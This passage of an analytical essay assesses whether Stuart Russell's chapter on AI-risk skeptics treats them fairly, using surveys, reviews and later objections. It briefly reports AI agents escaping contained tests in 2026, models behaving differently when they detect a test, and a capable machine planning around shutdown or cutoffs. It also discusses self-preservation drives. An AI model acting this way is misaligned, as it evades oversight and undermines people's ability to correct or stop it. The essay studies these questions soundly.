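
Etzioni's complaint was also wrong about some of the people he had in mind. In a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, he said that trying to stop AI from turning evil ignores its potential benefits, and then cited Hawking's remark that AI would be either the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. Hawking had plainly considered the benefits, and so had Russell, whose 2015 article on research priorities begins with them. This is the simplest answer to Etzioni, but Russell doesn't use it in the chapter.

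During his exchange with Musk, Zuckerberg said that anyone "arguing against AI" was arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. That conditional claim may be true of someone who wants to stop AI, but Musk was investing in it. In the magazine extract, Russell asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity."

Russell's main answer has two parts. If AI had no potential benefits, nobody would have a reason to build it, so a warning about advanced AI already assumes that the benefits are large. And if people don't deal with the risks, there will be no benefits. He supports the second part with the history of nuclear power, which grew much more slowly after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl.

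Those figures stop before the Fukushima accident of 2011, so they can't show its effect. The accidents weren't the only cause of the slowdown. American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors by the time of Three Mile Island, partly because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Reactors still supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. Nuclear power therefore shows that accidents can reduce a technology's benefits, but Russell's claim that there will be *no* benefits is true only of a disaster from which nobody recovers.

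It also isn't evasive to raise the benefits of AI in order to ask how much risk they justify. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. Suppose AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that a one-year delay would lead to 600,000 more. The delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 600,000 divided by the eight billion people alive, or about 1 in 13,000. Someone who thinks it would reduce the chance by less than that has a reasonable argument against delay. But Russell wasn't asking for a delay in 2019, so Etzioni and Zuckerberg had no such deaths to point to.

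### Did anyone ask for silence?

Russell calls silence "the most extreme form of deflection." He gives two examples besides Pinker's remark about a culture of safety. One is the AI100 panel's warning that if society approaches AI "primarily with fear and suspicion," the resulting missteps will slow AI's development or drive it underground, which will impede work on safety.

Russell quotes the warning accurately, but the panel was discussing the public's attitude and didn't tell anyone to keep quiet. Five pages later, the panel calls "a vigorous and informed debate" about how to steer AI "an urgent and vital need." It also recommends more public and private spending on research into fairness, security, privacy and the effects of AI on society. Barbara Grosz, who chaired the project's standing committee, used almost the same words as the warning to argue for openness. In Nanowerk (2016), she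 said that transparency about the challenges of designing and deploying AI would "avert unjustified fear and suspicion."

But the panel wanted a debate about other risks. Grosz and Stone later explained that the panel had deliberately given little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, and in 2018 they still described general-purpose AI as science fiction. A reader worried about losing control of machines would have found reassurance in the report but hardly any discussion. Russell could fairly have accused the panel of neglecting the risk he cared about, but that is different from accusing it of asking people not to mention that risk.

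Russell's other example is Atkinson, who he says made a similar argument in the 2015 debate. In an endnote, Russell summarizes the argument as a claim that mentioning risks is likely to reduce funding for AI. He doesn't tell readers that he was on the panel himself.

In *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, a summary of the debate for ITIF, McQuinn (2015) reported that Atkinson agreed people should already be working on safety precautions. But Atkinson warned that "harping on potential threats too much" and describing doomsday scenarios could dry up research funds or create a backlash. InsideSources also reported that he supported funding for safety measures. According to CIO, he even agreed that if the risk was too high, people should give up the benefit, however important it was.

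Atkinson mostly asked for a different tone, but according to InsideSources, he also rebuked his fellow panelists because he thought their earlier remarks had given politicians and journalists the idea that robots might kill everyone. Soares answered that even a five percent chance of AI wiping out the human race would be a huge deal. Someone who believes that can speak more calmly, but can't satisfy Atkinson without leaving out the risk of extinction. Russell's paraphrase, "Don't mention the risks," overstates Atkinson's overall position, though it is fair to what he said about extinction.

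The two sides partly agreed about the tone. Soares admitted that press coverage was often sensational and complained that it was hard to appear in an article "without two pictures of the Terminator." Russell accepts on page 158 that there are valid questions about how to describe risks to the media. ITIF had used the same imagery to advertise the debate. Its announcement, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), listed that year's films about digital villains and asked whether the sky was really falling.

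Atkinson's prediction about money has not come true. Warnings about AI have become much louder since 2015, and investment in AI has grown enormously. Alarm can also raise money. In the week of the debate, according to FedScoop, Musk gave $7 million to researchers studying the risks.

### Machinists and anti-machinists

Russell takes his model of tribalism from Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, set in a country that has destroyed most of its machines. Butler describes a dispute between machinists, who see little or no risk that machines will come to dominate people, and anti-machinists, who think people can escape domination only by destroying the machines. On page 159, Russell complains that neither side tries to work out how people could keep machines and still control them.

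He sees the same pattern in the arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified organisms and fossil fuels. The symptoms he lists are mutual distrust, irrational arguments and a refusal to concede any reasonable point that might help the other tribe. Each tribe treats its more honest members as traitors, so only its most extreme members can speak for it, and the other side is least likely to listen to them.

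Some officials shared this worry. In 2016, advisers to British Prime Minister David Cameron invited Russell to 10 Downing Street because they feared that the AI debate was starting to resemble the one over genetically modified organisms, which they believed had led to premature and overly restrictive European rules on producing and labeling modified food. Russell writes that their concerns "had some validity." The AI100 panel and Atkinson similarly feared that public alarm would lead to bad regulation, yet Russell presents their warnings as attempts to deflect attention from the risks.

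### Testing the diagnosis

Russell knows that identifying someone's motive for an argument doesn't refute it. On page 153, he objects that people who accuse their opponents of ignorance are trying to discredit the messengers. He mostly avoids this mistake, because he answers the skeptics' arguments as well as guessing why they make them. But the guess still affects how readers judge the skeptics, and he offers no direct evidence for it, such as an interview or a private letter. In the book, he suspects that tribalism and a natural desire to escape the gorilla problem explain the AI100 panel's remark about superhuman robots. In the magazine extract, he calls tribalism the "main reason" and omits the desire to escape the problem.

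Russell's list of symptoms can serve as a rough test. If the skeptics were defending a tribe, we would expect them to concede nothing and their opinions to depend on whether they belonged to the field.

| Person | Connection to AI | What loyalty could explain | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson | Heads a pro-technology think tank | Accused worried researchers of Luddism | Supported funding for safety |
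| Etzioni | Ran an AI institute | Complained that pessimists forget the benefits | Thought malevolent AI worth considering in the long term |
| Zuckerberg | Runs a company that builds AI | Treated warnings as opposition to AI | Nothing in the remark Russell quotes |
| Arkin | Roboticist | Wanted basic research to go ahead | Called AI researchers and roboticists "an arrogant crew" who need outside help |
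| Pinker | None | His wider defense of progress, at most | Was skeptical without belonging to the field |
| Russell | Co-wrote the field's textbook | Nothing | Warned about his own field |

Loyalty to the field explains, at best, only some of the skeptics' replies. It fits Zuckerberg's and partly fits Atkinson's, but most of the others either conceded too much to be defending the field or had no field to defend. Russell's examples are also less independent than they look, because Etzioni and Brooks both sat on the AI100 panel. The chapter may show a few colleagues agreeing with one another more than a whole field defending itself.

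Researchers who remembered AI's slumps also had good reason to distrust grand predictions of any kind, including talk of superintelligence. After a critical government report in 1973, Britain's Science Research Council sharply cut its support for AI, and the field went through another slump at the end of the 1980s. Russell's AI course at Berkeley had 25 students in 1990, compared with more than 900 by the time he wrote the book.

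If the skeptics are tribal defenders of a technology, as Russell suggests, they should welcome optimistic predictions and reject pessimistic ones, whereas people protecting their field's reputation should be wary of both. Grosz and Stone's account of how the AI100 authors treated extreme positions fits the second explanation better. Protecting the field's reputation is still a kind of loyalty, but it comes from experience and can be sensible.

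Money is also a possible motive. In the 1950s, tobacco companies began to spread doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation, and fossil-fuel companies later did the same with global warming. AI companies could gain in the same way by playing down the risks. Zuckerberg had a company to protect, and Kenny, who told Congress to ignore the "fear-mongering," worked for IBM. But around the time Russell was writing, only two of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence had dismissed concerns about the risks, so as a group they were not behaving like the tobacco companies.

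The closest thing to direct evidence of motive concerns Etzioni. He ran an institute that Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up partly to counter messages that AI could threaten humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. Etzioni therefore had a professional reason to argue as he did. But Allen may have hired him because he already held that view, and being paid to make an argument doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

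Critics make the same accusation against people who warn about AI. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that the story of a coming superintelligence comes from "particular corridors of power" and has little to do with scientific consensus. In Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, an artist who works with AI glitches describes a different kind of group loyalty. The artist writes that in policy and legal discussions, people who doubt the technology's power first apologize for sounding like skeptics, and sees the apology as a way of showing faith in the group. Researchers who study AI risk also depend on donors who take it seriously. If having a stake in the answer disqualified people from this debate, very few experts on either side could take part.

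### Calls for restraint after the book

In March 2023, Russell signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In October 2025, he signed the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

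By 2025, a skeptic who heard Russell discuss risks and concluded that he wanted to restrict research would have been right. That doesn't make the complaint in his book unfair when he wrote it, because he had said in 2014 that no one in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and Soares had said much the same in 2015. The first letter and the 2025 statement were also narrower than a ban on AI research, since the letter left most of the field alone and the statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition. Russell said the statement was not a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Still, it would stop people from building superintelligence until they met the conditions, and many researchers would reasonably call that a ban.

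Russell's change of position is consistent with what he wrote on page 154. If nobody has solved the King Midas problem and the machines are arriving anyway, people can avoid the gorilla problem only by limiting research. But then he needs an answer to "you can't control research" and can't dismiss it as a misunderstanding. The leading laboratories did not agree to the pause in 2023, which gave the skeptics some evidence for that claim.

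Skeptics now have actual proposals to argue with. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, responds to Andrea Miotti, who had called in the same magazine for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. It treats runaway superintelligence as a familiar science-fiction plot but agrees that advanced AI deserves "a thoughtful and appropriate regulatory framework," a combination that fits neither of Butler's camps.

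The two sides have also partly switched roles since 2019, when Russell complained about AI researchers who dismissed warnings from outside the field. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport describes several Anthropic employees who announced that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport, an academic computer scientist who works outside the AI companies, answered that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI.

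In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier," and Musk posted "Dario is right." According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

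Amodei and Zuckerberg both run companies that build AI, so loyalty to the field can't explain why they disagree. Commercial interest might, since a company near the front can gain from a coordinated slowdown that stops its rivals from catching up. But a critic could have found a selfish motive just as easily if the two men had taken the opposite positions.

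## Did the chapter pick weak opponents and leave out strong ones?

People who call the chapter unfair could mean that Russell misreported what his opponents said, that he picked weak arguments when better ones were available, or that he left out the best objections. One of these charges could be true even if the others are false.

There is no sign that Russell changed anyone's words, but his summaries are less reliable.

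| Target | Is the summary fair? | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Partly | Omits that he thought the threat remote but worth considering |
| AI100 panel | No | Turns a line about movie robots into a claim about human-level AI |
| Ng | Partly | Omits that he saw no productive way to work on the problem |
| Etzioni | Partly | Omits that he acknowledged the long-term problem |
| Popular Science | Yes | None |
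| Kenny | Yes | None |
| Zuckerberg | Yes | None |
| Atkinson | Partly | Omits his support for safety funding |
| Pinker | No | Credits an essay with a claim it doesn't make |
| LeCun | Yes, for the remark quoted | None |
| Brooks | Partly | Turns a prediction into a claim of impossibility |

Seven of the eleven summaries contain a mistake, and each mistake makes the skeptic's position easier to answer. If Russell had just been careless, some of his mistakes would probably have helped the skeptics. But a reader would still get a roughly correct idea of what Kelly, Ng and Brooks thought. The serious cases are Pinker and the AI100 panel, because Russell attributes views to them that the works he cites don't contain.

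### How common were these replies?

A weak argument deserves an answer if many people believe it. There is some evidence of what AI researchers believed before the book came out. In September 2016, Etzioni published a survey of when 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence expected superintelligence. None expected it within ten years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it to take more than 25 years, and 25 percent said it would never come.

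Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review, asking whether people should ignore a catastrophe just because most experts think it is more than 25 years away. They added that Etzioni could just as easily have written in his headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

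So Russell knew when he wrote the book that about 20 senior researchers had answered "never." He had also listed "will never happen" among the replies of people who dismissed the problem in a 2016 Scientific American article. His astonishment at the AI100 report therefore seems overdone, although an official report is a more public place for such a claim than a survey.

Vael Gates collected more detailed evidence in February and March 2022 by interviewing 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the website that publishes the transcripts, Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations.

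Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first, which is close to the King Midas problem, was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to make sure nobody shuts them off, which is Russell's point about instrumental goals. For each argument, 55 people said at some point that it was valid, while 40 never accepted the first and 36 never accepted the second. Many wavered, and at least 18 people called the first argument both valid and invalid in the same conversation.

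The researchers who disagreed mostly talked about how engineers work. They said developers would solve such problems in the normal course of building AI, developers would test systems and add safeguards, or nobody would design an objective that had these effects. Others expected people or other AI systems to keep watch. Some said humans have alignment problems too, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

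These replies are better than most of the ones in the chapter, and they resemble what LeCun said about safeguards and what Pinker said about testing. Russell's "can't we just" group covers particular fixes, such as a switch or a box, but not the view that ordinary engineering will catch the problem in time. The replies are the best evidence that he chose weak opponents. But they date from 2022, after the book came out, and researchers probably give more considered answers in an hour-long interview than in a remark at a conference.

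The interviews also show that some of the cruder replies were common. About 22 percent of the researchers thought that humanity would never develop advanced AI, usually because they couldn't see how current progress would lead to it. That is close to Etzioni's 25 percent, though the questions differed. The belief was not always firm, since nine of the 30 people who at some point said "never" also estimated when it might happen.

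These numbers are approximate. Gates didn't ask everyone every question, and one person sorted most of the answers into categories without a systematic check.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, whether they agreed or disagreed with nine statements. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers.

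| Statement | Agreed | Nearest part of Russell's chapter |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | It's too soon to worry |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | Avoid putting in human goals |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | Switch it off |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | None |
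| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | Close to Russell's own view |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Russell's own view |

More than five years after Russell answered people who want to switch the machine off, about a third of these experts still agreed with them, so he was not answering an invented or fringe opinion. In the magazine extract, he calls this response perhaps the most common among AI researchers. The survey doesn't confirm that, since more people chose "too far away," but the difference is too small to mean much in a group of 111.

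The answers also show that agreement with a statement can be weak evidence of what someone thinks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 percent agreed both that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field asked how well people knew the term *instrumental convergence*, AI safety researchers' name for the tendency of different goals to lead to the same subgoals. He found that 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. In the abstract, Field writes that only 21 percent "had heard of" it, but the paper's own table contradicts this.

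People who knew the term better were less likely to think they could always turn an AI off, with a correlation of −0.30. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in answers, and it could also arise because people who find the subject silly don't read about it. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the experts expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, although most barely knew the term. In Gates's interviews, about 30 people who had never heard of AI alignment still thought the argument for it was valid.

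The survey is not independent of the interviews, because Field drew its statements from 42 of Gates's transcripts. Field's response rate was only about 10 percent, and people who answer a survey about AI safety may care more about the subject than those who don't answer.

Neither study can show whether Russell was fair to prominent skeptics. A random conference author may never have thought about instrumental goals, but LeCun said he understood them perfectly well and thought designers could deal with them. The evidence supports Russell's choice of replies to answer, but doesn't show that they were the best the people he named could offer.

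### Two sentences that claim too much

Russell allows on page 146 that someone might reasonably dispute the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious danger, but he says he has yet to see a reasonable objection. Taken literally, the view is hard to dispute, because it already assumes that the machines are superintelligent and badly designed. Someone who thinks that nobody will build superintelligent machines, or that engineers will design them well, can still accept it.

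The chapter treats "it's impossible," "it's too soon" and the culture of safety as failed objections, but they are objections to a larger claim, that people should worry about such machines now. Russell can reasonably say that nobody has refuted the modest claim. Most readers will think he means the larger one, though, and the critics had more to say against that.

The other sentence comes at the end of the magazine extract, where Russell writes that the skeptics "have not even tried" to explain why people will never develop superintelligent AI. The book shows that some had tried. On page 149, Russell says that philosophers and mathematicians have been claiming for decades that intelligent machines are impossible, and that "several philosophers have exhumed" those claims in the debate over superintelligence. The extract reduces this passage to a remark that such claims "are not new," so a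 magazine reader can't see the conflict.

The philosopher John Searle, for example, argued in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book in The New York Review of Books that computers have no real intelligence, motivation or agency of their own, so it makes no sense to fear that they will decide to kill us. Russell's answer is that a machine's competence is what matters, whether or not it is conscious, but he can't say that nobody attempted a rebuttal.

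Russell may have been thinking only of AI researchers. Even so, most of the researchers he names didn't believe that superintelligence would never come, so they had no reason to explain why. Brooks thought human-level AI was possible in principle, and LeCun was working toward it.

The same sentence says that the skeptics have failed to explain why superintelligent AI will "necessarily" remain under human control. That is a very high standard. People board planes without proof that the plane can't crash, because they have good reason to think a crash very unlikely. Russell could answer that humanity can't risk even one such failure with AI. That is a reason to demand more confidence from a skeptic, but not certainty, which Russell doesn't offer for his own proposal either.

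### Objections available in 2019

Two of the most serious objections came from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked. In January 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a long report arguing that people could have superintelligent abilities without building a superintelligent agent. Drexler expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services. Each service would do a particular kind of task, with limited time and resources, and deliver the result to whoever asked for it.

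A company looking for a new drug might use one system to propose molecules, another to predict which ones are toxic and a third to plan trials, while people decide what to do next. Designing better AI systems would be another service, so progress could speed up without any one machine rewriting itself in pursuit of its own goal. Drexler accepted that people could also build dangerous agents, but he thought advanced services would help defend against them.

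None of Russell's types covers Drexler's services. The nearest are the Oracle and human–machine teams, but Drexler's services can do more than answer questions, and they need only finish a task and stop, not share a person's objectives in general. The coffee-robot argument is much weaker against such a system, because the system has little to gain from continuing to run after the job ends.

The best reply to Drexler is economic. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that act for themselves would beat passive tools, because a person who has to approve every step slows the work down. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, and they build them on general-purpose models rather than the narrow services Drexler described. But customers still mostly use these agents for a particular job, as he expected.

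Ben Garfinkel examined the classic arguments themselves, in a 2018 talk called *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?* and more fully in a 2020 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. One of his criticisms was that the usual story depends on a system suddenly jumping from modest to overwhelming abilities before anyone can react. If progress is gradual, people will see weaker systems misbehave and have a chance to learn from them.

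Garfinkel also doubted that a machine's abilities and its goals develop separately. The orthogonality thesis is about which machines could exist, not which ones people will build. Engineers usually improve a system's abilities and its behavior through the same process. A robot that smashes vases while it dusts isn't yet a good cleaner, and its makers would have to fix that before selling it as one.

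He made a similar criticism of the claim that most goals make power useful. For example, a plane with ten windows that can each be open or shut has 1,024 possible arrangements, and all but one have at least one window open. But it would be silly to predict that planes will fly with their windows open, because designers don't pick arrangements at random.

Russell's own example of the self-driving car fits Garfinkel's account quite well. The passenger keeps correcting the car's objective until it drives roughly as a skilled human would, so the car becomes competent and well behaved at the same time. Russell replies that nobody can correct a machine this way if it acts on the whole world, because there are no do-overs. His reply works if the first dangerous system arrives without weaker versions to learn from, which is what Garfinkel questioned.

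Garfinkel wasn't a skeptic in Russell's sense, because he still thought the risk deserved serious work. He was also the first author of *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 parody of the kind of argument Kelly makes. The parody argues that machines can never be larger than humans, partly because size has no single definition. Slate Star Codex's only complaint about Russell's chapter was that it didn't mention this paper.

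### Objections since 2019

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, published *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* in October 2022. She divided the case for danger into three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad for people, and systems with bad goals will probably bring about a bad future. She listed gaps in each step.

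The second step of the argument, for example, relies on the assumption that a machine's values must match ours very closely, because leaving out one important thing can ruin everything. Grace pointed to programs that generate pictures of human faces. Nobody gives these programs a list of features, but the faces they generate still have noses. Machines might learn human values equally well from examples.

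Grace's objection is a good one to Russell's argument about things missing from a list, because a system that learns from examples has no list. But a program that searches for the image that scores highest on some measure of "faceness" often finds images that score very well and look nothing like a face. A program that draws a typical face doesn't search this way. Bengio made a related point when he told LeCun that training a generator against a fixed discriminator fails. Grace's objection is therefore stronger for machines that imitate people than for those that maximize a learned score.

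Grace also argued that if the case for AI risk worked, corporations should already have destroyed everything of value, because they pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and want profit, which isn't what people ultimately care about. Russell uses the same comparison to support the case, saying that fossil-fuel companies outmaneuvered everyone else. Corporations show that people can live alongside powerful organizations with imperfect goals, though with serious harm. But corporations consist of people and work at human speed, which makes them easier to restrain than a machine might be.

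Like Garfinkel, Grace was testing a case she took seriously. Two months later she published an essay urging people to consider slowing AI down.

The philosopher David Thorstad attacked the idea of runaway self-improvement in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (Philosophical Studies, 2024). He argued that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. By one estimate, continuing to double the number of components on a chip at the same pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth can also hit bottlenecks, where one slow step holds up all the others, and physical limits on energy and materials. In many tasks, such as chess, huge increases in computing power have produced only steady improvements in performance.

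The rate of return matters because it determines whether the gains from repeated self-improvement have a limit. Suppose a machine's first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to its ability, and each later round adds 80 percent as much as the round before. The gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total never exceeds 50. At 95 percent, the limit is 200. The total grows without limit only if the percentage is 100 or more.

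The same calculation shows why Thorstad's argument isn't enough to reassure Russell. Fifty points could still put a machine well above people, and Russell's argument doesn't depend on runaway improvement. Slate Star Codex defended the chapter's scornful tone on these grounds. Bostrom had written about very fast takeoffs, but Russell argues only that AI will become smarter than humans at some point if technology keeps advancing, and that "maybe we should worry about this."

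The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a full alternative picture of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform society over decades, because companies and institutions take a long time to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

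Narayanan and Kapoor also think we should worry about power, meaning the ability to change the world, rather than intelligence, and that people decide how much power to give a machine. They expect a system to have to work reliably in less important jobs before anyone trusts it with a critical one. Meanwhile, engineers can control it with audits, monitoring, access limits, and automatic cutoffs. They consider making every system safe in itself less important than making society able to withstand failures.

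Narayanan and Kapoor's argument develops what Gates's interviewees and Pinker had said about testing and safeguards. None of Russell's types covers it, although his reply to "switch it off" applies to the automatic cutoffs if the machine is capable enough to plan around them. The argument also depends on companies being as careful as they expect. The evidence against that includes AI agents that got out of supposedly contained tests in 2026 and models that behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

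| Objection | Nearest type | Does the type cover it? | What Russell can say in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler: services can replace agents | Put it in a box; human–machine teams | No | Agents may be worth more, so people will build them |
| Garfinkel: goals and abilities develop together, and gradually | Avoid putting in human goals | Only a small part | There are no do-overs for a machine that acts on the whole world |
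| Grace: values that are nearly right may be good enough | None | No | A strong optimizer exploits small errors |
| Thorstad: self-improvement will slow down | It's impossible | No | His argument doesn't need a runaway |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI will spread slowly, under ordinary controls | It's too soon; switch it off | Only a small part | Ordinary controls may fail against a more capable machine |

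Russell has replies to all five objections, so they don't defeat his argument. But these replies are less decisive than those in the chapter, and most of them depend on facts about how people will build and use AI. The chapter's best replies, such as the one about chimpanzees, expose a mistake in reasoning. That method is much less useful against someone who makes no obvious mistake but expects AI to develop differently.

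### What reviewers thought

The Slate Star Codex reviewer asked whether Russell had gone too far and decided that he hadn't. He thought people have to "bend over backwards" to find arguments against such a modest claim, and that Russell treats those arguments with the contempt they deserve. But he was a friendly judge, since the chapter quotes him twice with approval, and he was judging the modest claim, which is the easier one to defend.

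Readers on forums devoted to AI risk mostly liked the chapter too, though one wished Russell had been more polite to LeCun. Another praised the book for debunking some of the particularly bad responses, though that is close to the charge that it chose weak opponents.

Critics outside that community had a different complaint. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review for Physics Today, Dihal (2020) admired Russell's clear and often funny writing and commended his treatment of present-day AI ethics. But she wanted him to answer whether people should pay so much attention to superintelligence when they are creating enough problems with the AI they already have, a question she considered central to the debate. She thought catastrophic global warming or a world war was more likely than superintelligence to ruin the lives of today's children.

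Russell mentions this kind of objection when he introduces deflection, describing people who say that "there are more important things to focus on than the end of civilization." The joke depends on superintelligence threatening to end civilization, which is part of what Dihal doubts. Of the three deflections that follow, whataboutery comes closest, but Russell illustrates it with people who praise AI's benefits and doesn't answer those who think other harms are more urgent. In Gates's interviews, 17 researchers said they worried more about misuse of AI, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

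Russell borrows Scott Alexander's point that both sides want a few bright people to work on the problem. Dihal, a skeptic, agreed but emphasized "a few." People who accept Alexander's point can still disagree about how much effort the problem deserves. Russell gives no figure, and the chapter includes no way to weigh this danger against others.

Leslie (2019) reviewed the book for *Nature* in *Raging robots, hapless humans*. He called it a major stride in AI studies, particularly for its emphasis on ethics, but thought it neglected the good AI was already doing against disease and climate change. He was also unconvinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. He found the book's account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent" and could see no intelligence in examples such as a household robot that cooks the family cat.

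That last objection resembles Pinker's and Mitchell's, and Russell partly answers it by distinguishing between understanding what people want and caring about it. The complaint about definitions is a bigger problem for the chapter, because Russell argues there that "smarter" has a clear enough meaning for people to worry about machines smarter than themselves. If a careful reader finished the book unsure what Russell meant by intelligence, Kelly's objection had more force than Russell allowed.

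### The best defense of the chapter

Russell wrote for the general public and answered what influential people had told it. Ordinary readers in 2019 had probably heard that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and almost none had heard of Drexler. Zuckerberg and LeCun worked for a company with billions of users, Kenny was advising Congress, and the AI100 report carried Stanford's authority. If Russell had ignored them to debate Garfinkel, readers would have kept believing the popular replies. The survey evidence strengthens this defense, because many researchers still gave the same replies years later.

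The timing also helps Russell's case. His publisher had page proofs by August 2019, seven months after Drexler's report came out. Garfinkel's full critique and those of Grace, Thorstad, and Narayanan and Kapoor came out after the proofs.

But Russell could have known about Drexler's argument. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Russell's own center, published a detailed summary of the report in the month it appeared. At least one of the better objections was also widely read. In 2017 François Chollet, a well-known AI researcher at Google, published the essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, which anticipated part of Thorstad's argument. Chollet wrote that science already improves its own tools, yet needs more and more people and money to keep a steady pace.

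The defense also applies only to Russell's choice of opponents. He could have said that he was answering popular arguments. Instead, he presented his list as "a quick tour of the highlights so far" in a debate about the future of humanity, and said that he had yet to see a reasonable objection. He was fair to treat the popular replies as popular and mostly bad, but unfair to let them stand for everything that could be said on the other side. The magazine extract was more unfair than the book because it drops the invitation to readers to do better.

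Russell made a complaint of this kind himself a few years later, after Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, wrote in an essay that AI can't be aligned with human values because people have never agreed on a single set of them. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports that Russell felt the essay gave an oversimplified, straw-man account of what alignment means to the people working on it. Russell said nobody he knew in the field wanted to put one universal set of values into a machine, and he pointed Gardels to the passage in his own book where he makes this point. He was asking a critic to find out what people in a field believe before dismissing their work. The chapter's treatment of the AI100 panel doesn't meet that standard, since Russell could have asked Brooks or Etzioni, both panel members, whether they thought human-level AI was impossible.
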